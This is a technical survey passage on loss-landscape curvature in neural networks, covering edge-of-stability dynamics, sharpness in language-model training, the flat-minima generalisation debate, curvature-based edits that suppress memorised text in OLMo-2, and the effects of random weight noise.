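Standard convergence proofs assume that the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tested this assumption with full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a step size of 2/600, the sharpness rose almost throughout training but never reached the $2/\eta$ limit of 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

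With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 and the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector, as the quadratic approximation predicts. The oscillations grew for about 215 steps, until the loss spiked. The loss then kept falling unevenly while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200, a regime called the edge of stability. On a true quadratic, the run would have diverged. In another run, the sharpness settled at the limit for a step size of 2/200. When the step size was then cut to 2/300, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only at the new limit.

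The effect was far larger in a standard image classifier, a VGG network trained on all of CIFAR-10. Along the path of infinitesimally small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping sharpness below the limit throughout would have required a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. Training with a step size of 0.16, for which the limit is only 12.5, took 329 steps.

Sharpening was weaker in wide networks, in shallow ones and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss the sharpness also fell at the end of training, because the loss curves less in the output scores once the model is confident. (The coin-flip model's Fisher information shrank near $p=1$ for the same reason.)

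### Why the oscillations do not blow up

The quadratic approximation has constant curvature, so it cannot describe a drop in sharpness. Damian, Nichani and Lee found the missing piece in 2023 by expanding the loss to third order. Suppose the weights oscillate around a point $\bar\theta$ along the top eigenvector $v$, with current displacement $x$, and write $S$ for the sharpness. The gradient at the displaced point is

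$$\nabla L(\bar\theta+xv)=\nabla L(\bar\theta)+xS\,v+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar\theta)+O(x^3).$$

The middle term produces the oscillation. The last term is the gradient of the sharpness multiplied by a number that is positive on both sides of the valley, so every step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness, and more strongly as the oscillation grows.

A loss with two weights shows the same thing exactly. Take $L=\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$ and let $r=w_1w_2-1$ be the error. The minima form the curve $w_1w_2=1$, where the Hessian is

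$$H=\begin{pmatrix}w_2^2&1\\1&w_1^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and $w_1^2+w_2^2$. A gradient step multiplies $w_1^2-w_2^2$ by exactly $1-\eta^2r^2$. A run that settles smoothly has $r$ close to zero and barely changes this difference. A run that keeps bouncing across the curve shrinks it (provided $\eta|r|$ stays below one), which moves the weights towards equal size, where the curve is flattest.

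Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average the oscillations out. Positive and negative displacements cancel, so only their variance $\sigma^2$ affects the smoothed path:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\eta\Big[\nabla L+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S\Big],\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{2\,\langle\nabla S,-\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

The value of $\sigma^2$ is chosen so that the oscillations cancel the progressive sharpening and the sharpness stays at exactly $2/\eta$. When several eigenvalues reach this limit together, a covariance matrix replaces $\sigma^2$. For a small vision transformer, the flow stayed close to the real weights over thousands of steps. It also predicted the variance of the oscillations in each of three unstable directions, even though the individual oscillations looked erratic.

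The loss along this averaged path never rises. A larger step size $\eta$ moves the weights along the path faster, but it also keeps them out of every region where the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, so training can end at a different network. The approximation gets worse at very large step sizes and after big loss spikes, and its errors are more common with cross-entropy than with squared error. It covers only full-batch training and assumes progressive sharpening, which nobody has explained.

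### Sharpness in language-model training

Language-model training uses small random batches, which lower the stability limit. Suppose the curvature along some direction varies from batch to batch with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$. Ignoring the additional jitter from gradient noise, the expected squared distance from the minimum changes by a factor of $(1-\eta\mu)^2+\eta^2s^2$ per step. The largest stable step size therefore falls from $2/\mu$ to $2\mu/(\mu^2+s^2)$, which is half as large when $s=\mu$. This fits an older observation by Jastrzębski and colleagues that small batches and large steps both lead SGD to regions of lower sharpness.

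The limit also depends on the optimiser. For Adam, it applies to the Hessian rescaled by Adam's running estimates of gradient size. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) derive a limit of $(2/\eta-\gamma)(1+\beta_1)/(1-\beta_1)$ for momentum $\beta_1$ and weight decay $\gamma$. This is about $38/\eta$ at the common setting $\beta_1=0.9$.

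Granziol and Juarev made it practical to compute single spectra of very large models, but tracking sharpness through a whole run requires a method that takes less computation. Kalra and colleagues take the optimiser's next update and find the smallest step size $\eta_c$ at which it would raise the loss. They double or halve a guess and then bisect the interval, which takes five or six forward passes. They define the critical sharpness as $2/\eta_c$. For gradient descent on a quadratic, this is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues weighted by the squared components of the gradient, so it cannot exceed the true sharpness but can fall far below it. If a tenth of the gradient's squared length lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 200 and the rest along eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1, the critical sharpness is 20.9. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) takes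 a similar shortcut by estimating sharpness from weight perturbations, and its estimate closely followed the true top eigenvalue through the pretraining of Pythia-14m.

In the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with seven billion weights, critical sharpness fell early in training, then rose through four trillion tokens of pretraining and a further 50 billion tokens of more selective text. The learning rate was falling during most of this rise, which raised the limit on sharpness, so part of the sharpening would be expected from the schedule alone.

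Researchers disagree about whether language models train at the edge of stability. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined models of up to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, they simulated further training on a quadratic approximation of the loss. Negative curvature made this simulation diverge at every learning rate $\eta$, because $1-\eta\mu$ is larger than one whenever the curvature $\mu$ is negative. Real training stayed stable, and they call this mismatch the edge of convexity. After they corrected for it, one simulated run was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times. Most checkpoints behaved similarly, but the edge of stability disappeared at low learning rates and at batch sizes below a threshold.

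Meterez and colleagues report an edge at every batch size in the transformers whose spectra they measured. Their simulations varied both batch size and learning rate, and at small batches gradient noise rather than step size set the limit. They object that changing the learning rate alone cannot distinguish the two causes. That is true, but it does not explain why Cai and colleagues found no edge at small batches, since instability caused by noise should also appear when the learning rate increases. The choice of learning rates may partly explain the difference. Meterez and colleagues tuned theirs for each batch size, and a run with a rate well below its optimum would be farther from the edge. The two groups also built their quadratics differently, one from the Gauss–Newton matrix and the other from the Hessian with a penalty added.

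The Muon optimiser replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a nearby matrix whose nonzero singular values all equal one, so the top eigenvalue is no longer the natural measure of sharpness. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, studied Muon without momentum in language models of 22 million to a billion weights. They found that a generalised sharpness suited to Muon's steps still levelled off. When gradient descent in one dimension is at its stability limit, a step leaves the loss unchanged and each update exactly reverses the one before. Under Muon, the expected change in loss was also near zero, but successive updates were far from reversing each other.

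These measurements can help in choosing a data mix for fine-tuning. Kalra and colleagues measured how far OLMo-2 7B could move along an update computed on one dataset before its loss on another rose. When the mix was mostly mathematical text, the pretraining loss was about ten times as sharp along the update as the losses on other tasks. A mix with roughly 70% pretraining text allowed the largest step without harming any task. When they trained on various mixes, 60% pretraining text gave the best balance between gains in mathematics and general knowledge. Sharpness does not fully explain fine-tuning, though, as *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that the loss becomes even more sensitive to weight changes during pretraining than the quadratic approximation predicts.

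### Why flat minima might generalise better

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber made the best-known case for flatness in *Flat Minima* (1997). They argued that a model that fits the data is less likely to have fitted noise if it has a short description length, meaning it takes few bits to write down. Weights along flat directions need less precision and therefore fewer bits. Cutting the curvature by a factor of 100 makes the tolerable error ten times as large and saves 3.3 bits. Their training algorithm searched for flat regions, and it predicted the stock market better than ordinary backpropagation and weight decay did.

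Another argument is that the training and test loss surfaces differ slightly, so the test minimum may lie a small distance $\delta$ from the training minimum. This mismatch raises the test loss by $\tfrac12\mu\delta^2$, which is small where the valley is flat. PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the test error of a randomly perturbed network, give a more careful version of this argument. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, bound the test loss under weight noise by the training loss under somewhat stronger noise, plus a term that grows with $\|\theta\|^2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the training noise. The bound is therefore lower for networks that tolerate noise that is large relative to their weights.

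The idea returned to prominence with *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, by Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues (2016). They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches containing a tenth of the training set. The large-batch networks fitted the training data as well but did worse on test data, and their loss rose much more steeply around the trained weights. The experiment does not isolate the effect of sharpness, because small batches lower the stability limit and would have produced flatter networks whether or not flatness improves generalisation. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry showed in 2017 that changing the learning rate and training for longer could close the gap in test accuracy.

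### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues pointed out that the same function can be represented by weights at a sharp minimum or a flat one. In the two-weight loss, for example, the product $w_1w_2$ is 1 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$, so a model that multiplies its input by $w_1w_2$ gives identical outputs at both points on any data. But the top eigenvalue $w_1^2+w_2^2$ is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second. Rescaling ReLU units has the same effect, so any ReLU network in which some unit affects the output can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing the function it computes.

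Gradient descent distinguishes the two points. With a step size of 0.05, the limit on the eigenvalue is 40, so a run can settle at $(1,1)$ but not at $(10,0.1)$. The eigenvalue describes how the optimiser behaves at each point, although the function is the same at both.

The rescaling objection rules out any theorem that raw sharpness alone determines test error. Sharpness and test error may still be correlated among the networks that training produces, since training seldom ends at extreme rescalings.

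One reply is to change the measure. If each weight's change counts as a fraction of that weight's size, the curvature matrix of the two-weight example becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}w_1^2w_2^2&w_1w_2\\w_1w_2&w_1^2w_2^2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

at every minimum, and its top eigenvalue is always 2. Kwon and colleagues introduced a measure of this kind, adaptive sharpness, in 2021. It cancels the rescaling of ReLU units but not the larger freedom in attention heads. Another option is to measure the volume of the low-loss region instead of its curvature.

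### Training for flatness, and comparing trained networks

Foret and colleagues took a more direct approach in 2020 with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains on the worst loss nearby:

$$L^{\text{SAM}}(\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\delta).$$

At a minimum with a quadratic loss, the largest increase in loss within radius $\rho$ is $\tfrac12\rho^2$ times the sharpness. Finding the true maximum takes too much computation, so SAM takes one step of length $\rho$ up the gradient, computes a second gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This doubles the computation needed for training, and it improved accuracy on many image tasks. SAM also changes other things about training besides the sharpness of the result, so its success is weaker evidence for the flatness hypothesis than it seems.

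Large comparisons of trained networks have given mixed results on whether sharpness predicts generalisation. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks, and some based on sharpness were among the best predictors of test performance. A year later, Dziugaite and colleagues found that no measure predicted generalisation reliably across every change of setting. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) examined adaptive sharpness in modern networks, mostly transformers. Adaptive sharpness correlated with settings such as the learning rate but only poorly with test error, and in several cases the sharper networks did better on data from a different distribution. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton could alter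 sharpness without affecting test accuracy by changing the learning rate and batch size together.

The edge of stability explains much of this pattern. If training drives sharpness to a limit set by the step size, batch size and optimiser, then differences in sharpness between networks trained with different settings largely reflect those settings. A difference in sharpness is better evidence about the learned functions if the networks share the same optimiser settings and rescaling the parameters doesn't change the measure. Even then, a more confident model can have lower sharpness without generalising better.

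Some recent work still finds a link. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore argued in *Hide & Seek* (2025) that the transformer results were poor because adaptive sharpness ignores the symmetries of attention. Using a measure that removes these symmetries, they found strong correlations with generalisation in both image and text models, though the direction of the correlation needs as much scrutiny as its strength. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) reports mixed evidence. In language models, ordinary SAM reached the lowest top eigenvalue of any method tested but had a worse validation loss than AdamW, the usual optimiser. The paper attributes this to SAM lowering sharpness through the output scores rather than through the way the function depends on the weights. A modified SAM that prevents this reached lower curvature than AdamW and generalised better.

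Jacobson and colleagues separated robustness to weight errors from accuracy on new images. They trained an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100 with random noise in its weights, scaled to their size, and then tested it with and without noise.

| Noise during training | Test accuracy, no noise | Test accuracy, noise 0.03 | Test accuracy, noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 72.0% | 47.1% |
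| 0.03 | 79.0% | 75.8% | 52.6% |
| 0.08 | 77.1% | 75.2% | 61.4% |

The network trained with noise of 0.08 scored 14 points higher than one given ordinary training under the strongest test noise, but about two points lower without test noise.

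## Separating memorised from general computation by curvature

Sharpness measures only the largest eigenvalue of the curvature around a trained network, but the eigenvectors contain more information. Each is a direction in weight space, so researchers can remove the weights' component along it and see which of the network's abilities suffer. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with language models in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. After they removed the flattest directions from a few layers, the models could no longer recite most of the training text they had memorised, but their scores on logical reasoning hardly changed.

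The experiment needs eigenvectors from the whole spectrum, including those with eigenvalues too small for Lanczos iterations to resolve in a large model. Merullo and colleagues approximated them using K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

### K-FAC for one linear layer

A linear layer multiplies an input vector $a$ by a $p\times q$ weight matrix $W$ to give an output $s=Wa$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the log-probability of an output token with respect to $s$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $W$ is the matrix $ga^\top$. The Fisher curvature along a change $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length one, is therefore the average of $(u^\top g)^2(v^\top a)^2$. K-FAC replaces the average of this product with the product of the averages:

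$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top g)^2(v^\top a)^2\big]\approx(u^\top\Sigma_g u)(v^\top\Sigma_a v),\qquad \Sigma_g=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top],\quad \Sigma_a=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top].$$

$\Sigma_a$ is the uncentred covariance of the layer's inputs, and $\Sigma_g$ is the uncentred covariance of its output gradients. The layer's block of the Fisher matrix is approximately the Kronecker product $\Sigma_g\otimes\Sigma_a$. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced this approximation to speed up training with a method that requires inverting the Fisher matrix. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the full block has $1.6\times10^{15}$ entries, while the two factors together have 116 million.

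The factors also give the eigenvectors. If $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma_g$ with eigenvalue $\gamma_i$, and $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma_a$ with eigenvalue $\alpha_j$, then the matrix $u_iv_j^\top$ is an eigenvector of the product with eigenvalue $\gamma_i\alpha_j$. These $pq$ matrices are mutually perpendicular, so they form a basis for the weight matrix:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top Wv_j.$$

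Each term detects one pattern in the input and writes one pattern to the output. Its curvature is high when the input pattern is common and strong and the predictions are sensitive to the output pattern. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers, which appear to be substantial in the measurements on Qwen.

### Why memorised directions look flat on average

In an illustration with invented numbers, a network is trained on 1,000 examples. Each example's loss has a curvature of 2 along a shared direction in the weights. One memorised example also depends on a direction of its own, along which its loss has a curvature of 100 and the losses of the other 999 have zero curvature. Averaged over all the examples, the curvature is 2 along the shared direction and 0.1 along the memorised one. The memorised direction is therefore 50 times as sharp as the shared one for that example, but one-twentieth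 as sharp on average. A step of 0.5 along it raises that example's loss by 12.5 and the average loss by only 0.0125.

Memorised examples can be sharp individually and yet occupy directions that are flat in the average over all examples. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, found high curvature around memorised images, though they measured it with respect to the image rather than the weights. Merullo and colleagues write that such idiosyncratic directions largely cancel in the average, but averaging only dilutes them, because no example contributes negative curvature to the Fisher matrix.

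K-FAC can make memorised directions look even flatter than they are. If both the input pattern and the gradient pattern occur in only one example out of 1,000, the true average contains a factor of 1/1,000. K-FAC multiplies two averages that each contain this factor, so its estimate is 1,000 times too small, for example 0.0001 instead of 0.1. This may help separate memorised directions from shared ones, but it makes the small eigenvalues poor estimates of the true curvature.

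### Deleting the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion weights. They computed the K-FAC factors from about 20 million tokens of training text. For the 7B model, they also collected 1,000 passages from the pretraining data that the model had memorised, meaning it correctly predicted the next 48 tokens after a 64-token prefix. They used half of these passages to choose the settings of the edit and the other half to test it. They also tested it on historical quotations.

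In one late layer of the 7B model, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text. The edit therefore ranks the terms $C_{ij}u_iv_j^\top$ by their curvature $\gamma_i\alpha_j$, keeps the highest until they make up a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets the remaining coefficients to zero. If the invented network had ten shared directions with curvature 2 and fifty memorised ones with curvature 0.1, the total would be 25, and a threshold of 80% would keep exactly the ten shared directions. For the 7B model, the best setting kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25.

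They compared the edit with two others. BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method, trains a mask that deletes individual weights to raise the loss on a list of passages to forget without raising it on other text. The other edit deletes a matrix's smallest singular values and requires no data. They measured the damage to ordinary text by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss.

| Model and edit | Memorised passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
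|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B, curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B, singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| 1B, curvature edit | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B, singular values | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

The curvature edit suppressed far more of the quotations than BalancedSubnet, which was trained only on web passages. BalancedSubnet also often responded to a memorised prefix by repeating the word "measure". But the 7B results are weak evidence that curvature matters, because deleting small singular values worked about as well and did slightly less damage. The 1B model gives better evidence, because the curvature edit beat that deletion by 12 points on the quotations. Merullo and colleagues claim lower perplexity than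 BalancedSubnet, which is true only for the 7B model. Their method also needs some memorised text, which they used to choose the layers to edit.

The two methods differ more clearly in their image experiment. They trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet photographs and gave 10% of the images random labels, which the network could learn only by memorising. The curvature edit reduced recall of these labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. The network then gave the correct label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Deleting singular values suppressed the false labels equally well, but recovered only 58.9% of the correct labels and raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%.

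Neither result shows that the memorised text has left the weights. When Merullo and colleagues perturbed the position of the prompts, the average length of text that the edited 7B model reproduced verbatim rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They also expect that further training could bring memorised text back. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) suggests that memorised information can survive weight editing, though with a different method, MEMIT. On a small test model, MEMIT made recitation about ten thousand times less likely, but a simple classifier could still identify the memorised sequences perfectly from the residual stream.

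### Effects on reasoning, facts and arithmetic

The curvature edit hurt some abilities much more than others. These are the 7B model's scores, in per cent:

| Task | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| OpenBookQA, relevant fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| TriviaQA, source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
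| PopQA, from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| GSM8K, mathematical word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

The edited model did worse on factual questions mainly when it had to answer from memory. In mathematics, its errors seem to come from calculation. In one word problem, it reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, but its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Its average over the 27 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard also fell, from 49.9% to 47.5%, with the largest losses in arithmetic and counting objects.

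The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the unedited model, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city changed little. The dilution argument predicts this, since few training examples use a rare fact. The ordering from rare to common facts is approximate because Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data.

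Merullo and colleagues allow that language models may do arithmetic by memorising sums, but they also point out that rarely used directions could carry precise, sophisticated structure for calculation. Average curvature cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a correct addition algorithm that matters in one training example out of a thousand would look as flat as a memorised passage. Goodfire concedes in its plain-language account of the work, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, that the edit can be heavy-handed. The table supports this, since BalancedSubnet preserved nearly all of the arithmetic and factual recall that the curvature edit damaged.

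### Tests on networks with known noise

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea without K-FAC, using networks small enough to compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly. They did not repeat the language-model edit. They first added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to the CIFAR-10 training set and trained a ResNet-20 classifier until it fitted all the images. Keeping only the top 45 or so Fisher directions in the first layer preserved nearly all the accuracy on real photographs, but the network gave the assigned labels for fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, no cutoff removed the memorised noise labels while preserving accuracy on the photographs.

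They then trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels changed. The separation depended on which images they used to compute the Fisher matrix. When they used only correctly labelled images and edited all layers together, the top directions favoured the true labels. When the sample included mislabelled images, this advantage disappeared, although some individual layers still showed it. This makes the method less practical, because anyone who could identify the mislabelled images would have less need for it. Merullo and colleagues drew their images from the training set, apparently without filtering, and still got a clear separation, so the architecture or the K-FAC approximation may matter here.

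Bernstein and colleagues also measured how many examples each direction serves. If $c_i$ is example $i$'s own curvature along a direction, the participation ratio over $n$ examples is

$$\Psi=\frac{\big(\sum_i c_i\big)^2}{n\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 when all examples contribute equally and $1/n$ when only one contributes. In the invented network, the shared direction scores 1 and the memorised one 0.001. A direction with a curvature of 0.1 for every example would also score 1, although its average curvature equals that of the memorised direction. In the first layer of the network with noise images, the ratio fell about tenfold from the top of the spectrum to the bottom, and the noise images contributed mostly at the bottom. In the network with false labels, mislabelled and correctly labelled images contributed in constant proportion throughout the spectrum. The dilution argument therefore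 fits the noise images much better than the false labels.

The noise images shared some of their sharp directions. Deleting the nine sharpest directions for a single noise image lowered accuracy on the whole noise set from 100% to 75.6%, but lowered accuracy on the test photographs by less than one percentage point.

A linear model shows when deleting flat directions should help. It has $r$ informative inputs and $d$ random "barcode" inputs of variance 1, which say nothing about the true label but let the model fit errors in the training labels. Deleting the fitted barcode weights reduces the expected squared test error by

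$$\Delta R=V\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1},$$

where $V$ is the total variance of the label noise and $n$ the number of training examples. With 10 informative inputs and 200 barcode inputs, the gain is about a quarter of $V$ for 1,000 examples and 2% of $V$ for 10,000. The formula assumes that the edit can tell the two kinds of input apart. An informative input whose variance is below $1+\sqrt{d/(n-r)}$, or 1.45 in the smaller case, blends into the barcode directions. Deleting the flat directions then removes useful weights along with the noise, as may have happened with arithmetic.

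Edits that don't use curvature can also suppress recitation of memorised text. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports this effect from deleting attention heads that were not needed for a language benchmark. Deleting the same number of heads at random gave a much worse trade-off between recitation and language ability. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) traced how Pythia's loss on memorised sequences changed during training and found that the lower layers were the most involved. The curvature edit worked best in late layers of OLMo-2, so the layers where an edit works best may not be the ones most involved in memorisation.

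### Splitting weights by their effect on each input

K-FAC's directions are perpendicular and come from averages over the data. Two computations that share weights can lie along overlapping directions, and no perpendicular basis can match both. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) therefore introduces L3D, a method that learns the directions from individual examples. L3D takes the difference between the network's output on one input and its output on another, randomly chosen input, and computes the gradient of that difference with respect to the weights. It then learns a set of low-rank weight directions, which the paper calls subnetworks, such that a few of them can approximately reconstruct each gradient.

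Tests of L3D used small networks whose correct decomposition was known. One network compressed five inputs into two hidden units and reconstructed them. L3D found a subnetwork for each input, with a reconstruction error of 19%. Another network computed ten different mixtures of ten inputs through five hidden units, so the computations had to share weights. L3D again assigned one subnetwork to each input, with an error of 6.4%, and the mixing coefficients read off the subnetworks closely matched the true ones ($r^2=0.92$). When 30 inputs were active in groups of five, L3D found the groups and left its spare subnetworks unused.

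The hardest case was a network with four hidden layers that squared each of its five inputs. L3D still found one subnetwork per input, but the error rose to 32%, partly because the settings allowed fewer than one subnetwork per example on average. Even fairly large moves of the weights along one subnetwork mainly changed the corresponding output, but very large moves began to affect the other outputs.

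The correct decomposition of a real language model is not known. Chrisman and colleagues split one attention block of a language model, which had eight million weights and was trained on children's stories, into 100 subnetworks. Many were easy to interpret, such as one that predicts "you" after "Thank", but the reconstruction error was 40%. They also warn that the method relies on gradients at the trained weights, which may not predict what happens when the weights move far.

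Related work, beginning with *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, tests larger changes directly by deleting parts of the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, possibly more than the matrix has rows or columns, and trained the pieces so that each input needed as few as possible. An adversary searched for the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose partial deletion most damaged the output, and training penalised that damage. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads, so deleting heads one at a time would not isolate them.

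## How networks behave when their weights are randomly changed

Adding random noise to a network's weights and running it again takes only forward passes, so researchers can do it to models of almost any size. Computing K-FAC factors, by contrast, takes gradients over millions of tokens. The results of adding noise are hard to interpret because they depend on how large the noise is, which weights it is added to and how researchers score the perturbed network.

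### The average effect of Gaussian noise

Let $z$ be a list of $d$ independent standard normal numbers and let $r$ set the scale of the noise. Write $g$, $H$, $T$ and $Q$ for the first to fourth derivatives of the loss at the trained point. Then

$$L(\theta^*+rz)=L(\theta^*)+r\sum_i g_iz_i+\frac{r^2}{2}\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}z_iz_j+\frac{r^3}{6}\sum_{i,j,k}T_{ijk}z_iz_jz_k+\frac{r^4}{24}\sum_{i,j,k,l}Q_{ijkl}z_iz_jz_kz_l+\dots$$

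The vectors $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely. Swapping them reverses the sign of every term with an odd number of $z$ factors, so those terms average to zero. In the second-order term, $z_iz_j$ averages 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, which leaves only the diagonal of $H$. In the fourth-order term, the average is nonzero only when the four indices match in pairs, and there are three ways to pair them. The result is

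$$\mathbb{E}\,L(\theta^*+rz)-L(\theta^*)=\frac{r^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}H+\frac{r^4}{8}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial^4L}{\partial\theta_i^2\,\partial\theta_j^2}+O(r^6).$$

The formula has no gradient term, so it also holds at checkpoints before training has converged. Ji and colleagues use the same expansion for the KL divergence, with the Fisher matrix in place of $H$, and measure both terms in Pythia-1B.

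For the one-weight loss $c^2w^2+w^4$ with $c=0.01$, Gaussian noise of standard deviation $r$ around the minimum raises the loss by $c^2r^2+3r^4$ on average. The quartic term exceeds the quadratic term once $r$ passes about 0.006. At $r=0.1$ it is 300 times as large, so a noise experiment at that scale gives almost no information about the Hessian.

The loss increase varies from one random perturbation to another. At a minimum with a quadratic loss, its standard deviation divided by its mean is $\sqrt{2\sum\mu_i^2}\,/\sum\mu_i$, where $\mu_i$ are the Hessian eigenvalues. This ratio is 141% if one eigenvalue accounts for all the curvature and 1.4% if ten thousand equal eigenvalues share it. When many directions share the curvature, a single perturbation gives nearly as good an estimate of the expected increase as an average over many.

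### Random and chosen directions

Suppose, for illustration, that a network has a billion weights, a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 200 and a trace of 10,000. Noise with $r=0.001$ has a total length of about $0.001\times\sqrt{10^9}\approx32$. Its component along any one direction, including the steepest, is typically only 0.001. The steepest direction therefore adds about 0.0001 to the loss, and all billion directions together add 0.005.

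Moving the weights 0.007 along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, $\mu_{\max}$, also raises the loss by 0.005, although this move is about 4,500 times shorter than the random one. In general, a random move must be $\sqrt{\mu_{\max}/\bar\mu}$ times longer to raise the loss by the same amount, where $\bar\mu$ is the average eigenvalue. This ratio is large because most eigenvalues of a large network are tiny. Tolerating random noise is therefore weak evidence that a network can tolerate a deliberate change of the same length.

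Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random and worst-case directions in three chat models with seven or eight billion weights. They used gradient steps to find a damaging direction, then scaled it to the length of a random Gaussian vector. Every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest step they tried along it. This is unsurprising, because even small noise per weight adds up to a long vector. Noise of 0.0005 per weight across seven billion weights has a length of about 42. The experiment confirms that such damaging directions exist, but it doesn't establish how short a change along them could be and still cause a collapse.

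Robustness to random weight changes is related to robustness to changes chosen to increase the loss, at least in image classifiers. Jacobson and colleagues found that training with SAM, which uses the chosen kind, protected a network from weak random noise better than training with random noise did. Most of that advantage disappeared under strong noise.

### Choices that decide the result

Chen and colleagues add noise of the same scale to every weight. Noise with a scale of 0.005 typically changes a weight of 0.02 by 25% and a weight of 1 by 0.5%. Ji and colleagues scale each matrix's noise to the size of its entries for this reason, and Jacobson and colleagues scale theirs to the largest weight in each filter. Multiplicative noise, which replaces $w$ with $w(1+rz)$, is scaled to each weight separately.

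The two-weight loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$ shows how additive and multiplicative noise differ. The points $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ compute the same function, but to second order, additive noise raises the loss by an average of $r^2$ at the first and about $50r^2$ at the second. Multiplicative noise raises it by an average of $r^2$ at both. However, multiplicative noise never changes a weight that is exactly zero, so it cannot show the effect of adding a missing connection.

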